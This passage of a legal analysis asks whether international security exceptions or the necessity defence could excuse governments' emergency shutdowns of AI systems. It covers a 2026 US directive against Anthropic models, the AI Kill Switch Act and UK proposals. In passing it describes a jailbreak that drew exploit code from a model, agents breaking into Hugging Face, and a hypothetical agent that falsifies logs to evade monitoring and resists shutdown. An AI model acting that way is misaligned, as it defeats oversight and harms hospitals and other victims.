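# Whether international security exceptions could legally protect emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI systems

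## How can international law excuse a state that breaks its obligations?

An emergency AI shutdown is a government order that takes an AI system out of service because officials judge it too dangerous to leave running. An order that affects only people at home is mostly a matter of domestic law, but shutdowns often affect people abroad too. A government may stop a foreign firm's AI service from operating in its territory, halt and take over a foreign-owned data centre, or order a domestic developer to stop serving users in other countries. In the extreme case, it might disable a system on another state's territory without that state's consent. Any of these actions could break the state's commitments on trade or foreign investment, or the rules that protect other states' territory.

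A government accused of such a breach would probably invoke either a security exception or the necessity defence. A security exception is a treaty clause that lets a state depart from the treaty to protect its essential security interests, usually read as the core functions of defending territory, population and public order. The necessity defence is a rule of general international law that excuses a breach when it was the only way to meet a grave and imminent peril. The two sound alike, and an arbitral tribunal once wrongly treated them as the same test in a case where it awarded an American investor US$133.2 million against Argentina.

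### What counts as a breach

International obligations come mostly from treaties and customary law. A treaty binds the states that have joined it, on the terms they agreed to. Customary law binds states without a treaty because they follow its rules in practice and accept them as law.

A further set of customary rules applies when a state breaks an obligation of either kind. The standard statement of these rules is the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility (the ILC Articles), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles cover who is responsible for a breach, what excuses it and what the state then owes, but not the content of trade or investment law. They are not a treaty. Bodansky and Crook, in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, record that the UN General Assembly commended the text to governments in December 2001 and left its future adoption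 open. The text's authority depends on courts accepting particular articles as statements of custom, and courts have accepted several of the articles relevant here.

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it at the time.

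International law attributes the acts of legislatures, ministries, courts and local governments to the state. An order from an AI safety agency is therefore the state's act, even if the agency is independent under domestic law or exceeded its powers. A French-Mexican claims commission held that a federal state is responsible for the acts of its member states even where the constitution gives the central government no control over them, so the United States would be responsible if California ordered a foreign-owned data centre offline.

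A government is generally not responsible under international law when a company chooses on its own to withdraw its model from a foreign market, but the withdrawal counts as the state's act if the company withdrew because a ministry instructed it to.

A state also cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own domestic law. In the 1989 *ELSI* case, which arose from an Italian mayor's requisition of an American-owned factory, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, reasoned that the requisition could have violated Italy's treaty with the United States even if Italian law had entirely justified it. Similarly, an AI shutdown might still breach a treaty even if it were carried out under an emergency law with every procedural safeguard.

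A state can breach an obligation even if it meant well. Unless the obligation itself has a mental element, such as intent, the International Law Commission wrote, "it is only the act of a State that matters". A state whose officials sincerely feared an AI system will therefore usually need an exception or a defence to rely on that fear.

### No breach, an exception, or a defence

A state's simplest defense against a claim is that the shutdown broke no obligation, so the state needs no excuse. It may never have promised foreign firms access to its market for that kind of service, or the treaty may not have been in force yet. The claimant has to prove the breach.

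Alternatively, the state can accept that the shutdown would ordinarily conflict with the treaty but rely on an exception in the treaty's text. If the exception applies, the state has not breached the treaty, because the parties never promised to refrain from that conduct in those circumstances. An exception covers only the treaty that contains it, so a state cannot use a clause in a trade agreement to defend against a claim under an investment treaty. If the investment treaty has no security exception, the state has to rely on customary law.

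A customary defence can excuse a state that has breached an obligation. The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility list six such defences: consent, self-defence, countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps against a state that broke the law first), force majeure, distress and necessity. The Commission described them as "a shield rather than a sword", because they protect the state from the claim but leave the obligation in place.

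The ICJ made that distinction in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997). Hungary had abandoned its share of the work on a system of dams on the Danube, which a 1977 treaty required it to carry out, and it pleaded necessity. The Court rejected the plea. It added that a successful plea would only have relieved Hungary of responsibility for the breach. Hungary would still have failed to comply with the treaty, and necessity would not have ended its obligations under it.

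*CMS v. Argentina* (2011), a case note from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes a dispute in which the difference between an exception and a defence mattered a good deal. CMS, a US company, owned almost 30 per cent of an Argentine gas transporter. During the country's financial crisis, Argentina ended the transporter's right to calculate its tariffs in dollars and adjust them to US prices. CMS sued under the US-Argentina investment treaty. Article XI of the treaty allowed measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or for the protection of essential security interests. Argentina relied on both that clause and the defence of necessity under customary international law.

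The tribunal found that Argentina had failed the customary test of necessity, then rejected its treaty argument as though the same conditions applied. In 2007 a review committee called this a manifest error of law because the requirements were different and the tribunal had never examined whether Argentina met those of Article XI. A state can therefore fail the strict customary test and still win under the treaty. A government that has shut down a foreign firm's AI system would be wise to argue the treaty exception first and necessity only as a fallback.

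A state that makes either argument has to support it. The International Law Commission noted that when a state relies on a customary defence, the burden of justifying its conduct shifts to that state, which is often the only one that knows the relevant facts. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, the security exceptions similarly work as affirmative defences in World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes, so they matter only after another member has sued, and the member that invokes them carries the burden of proof.

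### What the state may still have to pay

A state that broke no obligation owes nothing for wrongdoing, but it may still owe money under a rule that makes payment a condition of acting lawfully. The International Law Commission gave the example of property taken for a public purpose, where the taking itself can be legal but failing to pay would be a breach. Such a rule matters much more for a state that seizes a data centre than for one that blocks a website.

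A treaty exception should lead to the same result, since it too means that no breach occurred, but the tribunal in *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021) disagreed. A Canadian mining company had sued over Colombian measures, and Colombia relied on an environmental exception in its trade agreement with Canada. Canada told the tribunal that where the exception applied there was "no violation of the Agreement and no State liability". The tribunal nevertheless held that the exception allowed Colombia to adopt the measure but did not rule out compensation for it (Mathews and Devitre, 2022, *New generation investment treaties and environmental exceptions*).

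IISD's *Eco Oro and the twilight of policy exceptionalism* criticised the tribunal for dismissing the clause in four pages of a decision of more than 400. The criticism seems right, because if the state did nothing the treaty forbade, it is hard to see what the payment would be for, unless some other rule requires it. Three years later, the tribunal declined to order any damages, as Law360's *Colombia Ducks Damages In Eco Oro's $700M Mining Claim* reported. But other investors can still rely on the tribunal's earlier reasoning on the clause, so a state that relies on an exception in an investment treaty can't be certain that it will pay nothing.

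Under Article 27(a) of the ILC Articles, a customary defence excuses a breach only while the circumstance that justified it lasts. When the necessity ends, in the ICJ's words, "the duty to comply with treaty obligations revives". If the danger shrinks gradually, the excuse shrinks with it, and the state must resume whatever part of its performance has become possible. A government that shut down an AI service over one dangerous capability would have to allow the service again once the developer had reliably removed that capability.

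Paragraph (b) leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss". The Commission declined to specify when a state must pay or how much, and left that to agreement between the states concerned. It kept the question open because, without the possibility of compensation, a state could shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent state. In the dams case, Hungary acknowledged that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner. A state that cuts foreign users off from a model to protect its own population is in a similar position, because the loss falls on users abroad who did nothing wrong.

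### The wording of the WTO security exceptions

The most widely shared security exceptions are those of the WTO, whose members have accepted separate agreements on goods (the GATT), services (the GATS) and intellectual property (TRIPS). The model for all three is Article XXI of the GATT, which dates from 1947. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reproduce the texts side by side. Article XXI opens with the words "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed" and continues in three paragraphs:

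- **Paragraph (a)** concerns information. A member need not hand over anything "the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests".
- **Paragraph (b)** concerns action. A member may take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", in three listed circumstances:
  - (i) the action relates to fissionable materials, the stuff of nuclear reactors and bombs, or to the materials from which they derive;
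  - (ii) it relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
  - (iii) the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".
- **Paragraph (c)** concerns the United Nations. A member may act on its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain international peace and security, for instance by carrying out sanctions that the Security Council has ordered.

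The words "which it considers" make paragraph (b) at least partly self-judging, meaning it leaves some of the decision to the state that invokes it. The list of circumstances keeps the paragraph from covering every measure that a government labels as security. The list does not include dangerous technology as such or a purely domestic emergency.

Article XIV *bis* of the GATS adapts the GATT security exception to services. It replaces the arms trade with services that provision a military establishment, and adds fusionable materials to fissionable ones. Its second paragraph, which has no counterpart in the GATT article, requires members to inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services "to the fullest extent possible" of measures they take under paragraphs (b) and (c), and of when those measures end. This duty would apply to a government that blocked a foreign AI service and relied on either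 of those paragraphs. Article 73 of TRIPS repeats the GATT text almost word for word, without the duty to inform.

### Who can sue, and where

Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, so a company whose AI service a foreign state has blocked must persuade its own government to bring one. The complaining government must first request consultations. If these fail, the case goes to a panel, the first-instance tribunal. This process is slow by the standards of an AI emergency. Weiler and colleagues record that in the first dispute in which a panel interpreted Article XXI, Ukraine requested consultations with Russia in September 2016 and the panel's report came out in April 2019.

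Investors can go to arbitration themselves if their home state has an investment treaty with the host state that allows it. CMS brought its claim at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank institution. As IISD points out, the case confirmed that a minority shareholder may sue in its own right where the treaty counts shares as investments, so shutting down one company could bring claims from several of its foreign shareholders. But the treaty protected investments "in the territory" of the host state. Under such wording, the owner of a seized data centre has an obvious claim, while a firm that serves local users from servers abroad may have no investment there to protect.

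Errors are also hard to correct. The committee that found the mistakes in the CMS award could not replace the tribunal's view with its own, because ICSID annulment is not an appeal. It left the ruling on Argentina's defences in place.

The ICJ hears only disputes between states, and only with their consent. States can consent in advance by a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, which covers disputes over whether a breach occurred and what reparation the state owes. Neither the United States nor China has such a declaration in force, and they have no investment treaty with each other. If one of them disabled an AI system inside the other, there might well be no court or tribunal that could hear the case.

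International law still applies when no court can hear the case. A state is responsible as soon as it commits a wrongful act, and the injured state may then take countermeasures. It has no such right if the original act was lawful or excused. The legal defence a government gives other governments for a cross-border shutdown therefore bears on whether they may lawfully retaliate.

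## What AI shutdowns have states ordered or proposed, and which obligations could they break?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, to withhold two models from foreigners. This is the clearest case so far of a government forcing an advanced AI model offline. The order lasted 18 days and relied on export controls, which normally keep things like chips and weapons technology from rival states. American and British lawmakers have also drafted laws specifically for such shutdowns.

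### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two shared one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

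The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 on a Friday evening and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

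Another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. A statute lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick asserted this risk, as Reuters reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but gave no supporting facts. He also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out, and he applied a regulation about a defined set of countries to the nationals of every country.

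Officials gave the company a narrower reason, which was that Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic complained that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

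Anthropic's later tests are more damaging to the government's case. Every model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If that is right, Chinese intelligence had little to gain from this jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed an open letter supporting its position. But Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the public record gave the department some factual basis for its fear of diversion. The government's case for restricting Mythos 5 was therefore much stronger than its case for restricting Fable 5.

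The department lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's cooperation had "yielded significant progress" and released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That aim is broader than keeping a hacking tool from foreign spies, and another government would certainly quote his statement in a dispute.

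The United States could hardly deny that the order was its own act, but it would have more difficulty justifying it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the department for the factual basis and technical evaluation behind the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one.

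Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic because of an earlier dispute. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Nobody has proved that this was the motive, but the suspicion was hard to rebut because the government said nothing about its evidence.

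### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would replace this improvised use of export law with a dedicated power. It would apply to companies that operate a covered AI system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, counting their affiliates. A system is covered if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop such a system from running and to cut off its users.

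The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any one of four events outside structured testing would qualify:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
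- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run it).

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, and warn users where practicable. It would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the petition would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington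 to review the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu's office presented it as a response to the awkward use of export law in June and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026)). The bill doesn't fit the June case well. When a human user talks a model into listing software bugs, none of the four events has occurred, so the Secretary probably could not have used the new power against Fable 5, and the administration would have had to rely on export law again.

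In another respect the bill is very broad, because an AI system that hides one capability from a monitor causes a covered incident even if nobody is hurt. An order on that basis could be lawful under US law and still fall far short of the grave and imminent peril that the customary necessity defence requires. The bill would at least leave a better record than the June letter, because the Secretary would have to make a formal determination and report it to Congress.

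Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it before the end of the year, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

### California and the United Kingdom

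California's plans are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order calling for an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures. Chen (2026) reported in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* that Newsom wants a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models.

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of a debate in the British House of Commons on 16 June, contains a proposed clause on "last-resort powers". The clause would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in it, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the AI had contributed to a security or operational failure in important networks and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Officials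 could have enforced the rules by closing premises and turning systems off themselves, and the High Court could have ordered compensation. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The UK government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report repeated in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Any state that later claims a national block was necessary will have to answer that argument.

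Ministers have nevertheless asked for a power that could have much the same effect. Amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let them direct providers of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's goods or services, where ministers consider this necessary and proportionate to a national security risk. The supplier could be foreign, and the service could come from abroad. Such a direction could remove a foreign AI model from British hospitals and power companies while leaving it available to everyone else.

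The UK government tabled a further amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the amendment would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspecting a company does not shut down its systems, but it could give ministers evidence to justify a shutdown.

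### Why cutting the power would be slow

All these proposals assume that someone can carry out the order. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which nobody who controls the software shuts it down, and US authorities try to cut the electricity instead. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law.

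The report sets out a series of escalating responses. Officials or companies would first try to detect the problem, then revoke the system's credentials, shut down the model, shut down the whole facility and cut its network connections. Disconnecting the facility from the electricity grid comes last because it is the costliest and least precise step. Each step can fail. The developer may be unable to stop copies that run on other people's hardware, and a data centre operator may refuse to act until a court orders it to. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, so even disconnection may achieve little.

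Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computing capacity. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, and feeds the firm false logs to hide its activity from monitoring. The original developer has no operational control over the agent, so ordering that developer to shut it down would accomplish nothing. The authorities would have to find the right building and deal with its operator. The agent might also have reached computers outside US jurisdiction, where a US order to a utility could not cut off their power.

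If a government's ordinary orders fail, it will be tempted by more intrusive measures, such as taking over a foreign-owned facility or acting on another state's territory. Those measures involve different international obligations from a simple block.

### Which obligations are at stake?

Four examples cover most of what governments have ordered, proposed or might be driven to:

- **Blocked service:** a state stops a foreign firm's AI service from operating in its territory.
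- **Seized data centre:** a state halts and takes over a foreign-owned data centre and the model weights in it.
- **Export cut-off:** a state orders its own developer to stop serving foreign users, as the United States did in June.
- **Cross-border disabling:** a state disables an AI system located in another state without that state's consent.

A state will usually break no international obligation by shutting down a model used only within its borders, and the same can be true when a shutdown has large effects abroad.

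#### Blocked service

The WTO's services agreement, the GATS, covers services supplied across a border, including an AI service that answers users' prompts from servers abroad. Three of its duties are relevant to shutdowns. The most-favoured-nation duty in Article II requires a member to treat services and suppliers from one WTO member no worse than similar ones from any other country. It applies to nearly all services unless the member listed an exemption. The national treatment duty in Article XVII requires a member to treat foreign services and suppliers no worse than similar domestic ones. This duty and the market access duty in Article XVI apply only to the sectors that a member opened in its schedule of commitments, and only on the terms it set there.

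Many of these schedules date from the 1990s and have no entry for AI. They often have an entry for computer services that includes data processing, and a complaining government would argue that an AI model processes data for its users. The age of the wording would not necessarily defeat that argument. In 2009, in a dispute over China's restrictions on publications and audiovisual products, the WTO Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sent over the internet. The blocking state could still reply that the system provides a different service, such as medical or legal advice, on which the state made no commitment.

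Even with a commitment in place, market access is the weaker claim against an order that applies to a single model. Article XVI forbids only certain limits, mostly numerical ones such as a cap on the number of suppliers. The Appellate Body held in 2005 that a US ban on remote gambling services amounted to a cap of zero, and a law that closed a market to all foreign AI services could breach Article XVI for the same reason. An order against one dangerous model is harder to describe as a cap, because the firm's foreign competitors can still enter the market.

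Discrimination is the more natural complaint. A state that blocked a foreign model would risk breaching national treatment if it left an equally capable domestic model running, and the most-favoured-nation duty if it left one from a third country running. A complainant could use evidence like Anthropic's test results to show that rival models that stayed online did the same thing as the blocked one.

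The state would answer that a dangerous model and a safe one are not "like" services. But WTO tribunals judge likeness mainly by whether services compete with each other, and customers may see two models as close substitutes even if only one can help someone break into a bank. The tribunal might then consider the danger only if the state invoked an exception. A government that applied the same safety threshold to every model, regardless of origin, would have a good chance of showing no breach, and so of not needing an exception.

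#### Seized data centre

Taking over a foreign-owned data centre brings more serious obligations into play. Investment treaties commonly require fair and equitable treatment, equal treatment with local investors and compensation for expropriation (the taking of an investor's property). Customary law protects foreign-owned property even where no treaty applies. The GATS may also apply, because it covers services that a foreign firm supplies through a local establishment.

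An investment treaty does not ordinarily guarantee a business uninterrupted operation, so an even-handed order to shut down for three days might breach no obligation. The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to a temporary halt than a seizure, since it would require the company to preserve its model weights but not hand them over. The British clause would have let officials enter and close the premises, and a closure lasting months would look much more like a taking.

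The Brown scenario also shows that one building may contain several foreign investments. One company may own the data centre, another may rent the machines and run the agent, and a third may own the rights to the underlying model. If they come from different countries, a single order could produce claims under different treaties, some with a security exception and some without.

#### Export cut-off

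The June directive cut off users worldwide, but it may have broken fewer trade rules than a block on one foreign chatbot would. The GATS duties on market access, national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment protect the services and suppliers of other members. Anthropic is an American supplier, and the foreigners who lost access were its customers. A government can do little under the GATS when its people lose access to a foreign service because the seller's own state forbids the sale.

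A foreign firm that used the model to provide its own services might have a better argument. From 26 June, approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 again while most foreign firms could not. A foreign cybersecurity company selling in the United States could complain that it had to compete without a tool its American rivals had. The argument is possible because national treatment covers measures that affect the supply of services. But the company's government would have to find a US commitment on that kind of service and show that the approved organisations competed with the company.

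For goods, Article XI of the GATT prohibits restrictions on exports other than duties, taxes and charges, expressly including those made through export licences. The June letter imposed such a licence requirement. But Article XI applies only to a "product", meaning a good, and it is doubtful that access to an AI model is one. A disk that carries model weights across a border is plainly a good. The status of a download of the same weights is disputed, because WTO members have never agreed on how to classify digital products, despite opening a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998. Remote use of a model looks much more like a service, because the user receives only replies to prompts and never the weights.

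US lawyers are debating a similar point in domestic law. The *Harvard Law Review* essay called it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model's technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

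A WTO panel would not be bound by the American label, but the United States would find it awkward to argue that a licence requirement for the "export" of a "model" had restricted no exports. Its better argument would be that remote access is a service, which would take the measure outside Article XI and leave the complainant with only the limited protection of the GATS. That argument would be weaker if the government stopped a company from sending the model weights to a foreign customer.

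Some regional agreements avoid the problem of classification. Article 19.11 of the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each party from prohibiting cross-border electronic transfers of information for the business of persons the chapter covers, with an exception for legitimate public policy. Cutting off a Canadian company from an American model's answers would fall under that rule more easily than under either of the WTO agreements. Canada might therefore have a claim over a cut-off when a country with only WTO rights would not.

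#### Cross-border disabling

The main obligation governing an operation against a system on another state's territory is the customary duty to respect other states' sovereignty. Trade law has little relevance. An operation that destroyed equipment or endangered people could also fall under the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. States disagree about whether a purely remote operation that causes no damage breaches sovereignty. A territorial state that consents to an operation cannot complain about anything done within the terms of its consent.

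The strength of another state's complaint about a shutdown depends heavily on who acts and where. If the US government orders an American company to switch off its own servers in Ireland through its ordinary controls, no American official acts on Irish territory, and the case resembles an export cut-off. If a US agency breaks into those servers and disables them itself, Ireland has a much stronger complaint. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Secretary to investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law", but it would not authorise the break-in. Its shutdown orders are addressed to companies, which may already have lost control of the AI system.

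## Can a state be the sole judge of its own security?

When a government blocks a foreign AI service and invokes a security exception, whether a tribunal must accept its claim that the block was necessary depends largely on the treaty's wording. Some clauses require a measure to be "necessary", while others require only that the state "considers" it necessary. A few agreements oblige the tribunal to accept the state's claim as soon as the state makes it.

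### How the clauses differ

| Wording | Examples | List of circumstances? | Who judges necessity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "necessary to protect its essential security interests" | US friendship treaties with Iran (1955) and Nicaragua (1956) | No | The court |
| "which it considers necessary", with a list | GATT Article XXI, GATS Article XIV *bis*, RCEP Article 17.13 | Yes | Mainly the state |
| "that it considers necessary", without a list | CPTPP Article 29.2, USMCA Article 32.2 | No | Mainly the state |
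| The same, with a footnote binding the tribunal | US-Korea trade agreement, Article 23.2 | No | The state alone |

The American friendship treaties of the 1950s did not list the circumstances in which a state could act for its security, but they let a court decide whether a measure was necessary. The GATT largely lets the state decide what is necessary, but only in the circumstances it lists. Two newer agreements have neither limit. One is the USMCA, the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. It replaced NAFTA, which had a list much like the GATT's, so the negotiators presumably left the list out on purpose. The other is the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that includes Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom.

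*The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception under Article XXI(b)(iii)* (Van den Bossche and Akpofure, 2020) describes the CPTPP clause as very similar to the GATT's. But the CPTPP clause lacks the GATT's list of circumstances, which matters a great deal for an AI shutdown because a CPTPP member doesn't have to show that there was a war or an emergency in international relations.

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which joins China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and most of South-East Asia, keeps the list and adds to it. The list also covers action to protect "critical public infrastructures", such as communications, power and water systems, even if private companies own them. It covers action in a "national emergency" too, so a purely domestic crisis can qualify.

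The US-Korea agreement goes furthest in making a state the sole judge of its own security. Under a footnote to its security clause, if a party invokes the clause in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". In *Seda v. Colombia*, Colombia relied on the same wording in its own agreement with the United States.

### Jurisdiction, review and deference

Governments that invoke these clauses often treat three separate questions as one. Jurisdiction is whether a tribunal may hear the dispute. Justiciability is whether a tribunal with jurisdiction may decide if the exception applies. The standard of review is how closely the tribunal examines the state's reasons.

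The WTO dispute between Ukraine and Russia over Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory shows how easily a panel's jurisdiction can be confused with its ability to review a dispute. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction and should merely record that Russia had invoked the security exception, as the extracts in Weiler and colleagues show. The United States at first agreed that the panel had no jurisdiction but, according to Van den Bossche and Akpofure, argued later in the case that the panel had jurisdiction over a dispute it could not review. They add that the difference often has little practical significance. That is true for the complaining state, which gets no ruling on the measure either way.

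Jurisdiction depends mainly on what the parties agreed about settling disputes, and justiciability depends mainly on the wording of the security clause. A state that loses on both points can still win the case if the tribunal examines its reasons only lightly. This is roughly what happened to France in 2008, in one of four International Court of Justice judgments on such clauses.

### When a measure has to be "necessary"

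The first of the four judgments arose from the American campaign against Nicaragua's left-wing government in the 1980s. The United States mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked ports and oil installations, and in May 1985 imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua sued, partly under the 1956 friendship treaty. The United States refused to take part in the main hearings but had argued in an earlier pleading that the treaty's security clause put Nicaragua's claims outside the treaty.

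The International Court of Justice (1986) held that it could review whether the United States met the terms of the treaty's security clause. The parties had given the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty's "interpretation or application", which included disputes about that clause. The Court also noted that the parties could have used the GATT's phrase "considers necessary" but had not. It therefore had to assess whether the risk to American security interests was reasonable and whether the measures were "not merely useful but 'necessary'".

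The Court easily rejected the security defence for the mining and the attacks. The embargo was a harder case, since it was an economic measure of the kind the treaty dealt with, and the US president had found that Nicaragua's policies posed an "unusual and extraordinary threat". But those policies had been the same for four years, and the United States had criticised them throughout. Nobody had shown why they became a threat to essential security in May 1985, so the Court could not find the embargo necessary. The president's finding also could not justify earlier US actions. A government that tolerates a foreign AI model for a year and then blocks it overnight would face the same difficulty, unless it could point to a new capability or incident.

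The 1955 treaty between the United States and Iran had an almost identical clause. The US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in October 1987, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker, and again in April 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship. The United States said it had believed in good faith that the attacks were necessary, and argued that the Court should allow it "a measure of discretion". Iran accepted that the safety of American ships and crews was a reasonable security interest but denied that protecting it required destroying oil platforms.

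In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), the International Court of Justice rejected the American security defence by fourteen votes to two, according to the press release on the case. The judges reasoned that the parties to a treaty of friendship could not have meant its security clause to cover an unlawful use of force. They therefore applied the law of self-defence, under which the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and it failed to do so. The best evidence that Iran had laid the mine at issue was that others found nearby carried Iranian serial numbers, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The United States had also complained to Iran repeatedly about minelaying but never about military activity on the oil platforms it attacked, which made it harder to believe that it had to destroy them. Iran's claim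 also failed, because the Court found that the attacks had not breached the treaty's guarantee of free commerce between the two countries.

Lawyers often cite *Oil Platforms* to show that courts review necessity strictly, but the strict standard in that case came from the law on the use of force. The judgment repeats that necessity is not purely a matter for the state's own judgment, yet the Court expressly left open whether the treaty's security clause itself allows a state some discretion. Blocking a website involves no force, so the case is a weaker precedent than it appears for strict review of a state's decision to block a service.

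### When the state only has to "consider" it necessary

The contrast with the GATT in the Nicaragua judgment suggested that the word "considers" might rule out judicial review altogether. *Djibouti v. France* tested this outside trade law. Djibouti had asked France for its investigation file on the death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French judge. Under a 1986 convention, France could refuse if it "considers that execution of the request is likely to prejudice" its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The investigating judge refused because the file contained documents from the French intelligence services. France told the Court that these documents ran through the whole file, so it could not just remove them and send the rest.

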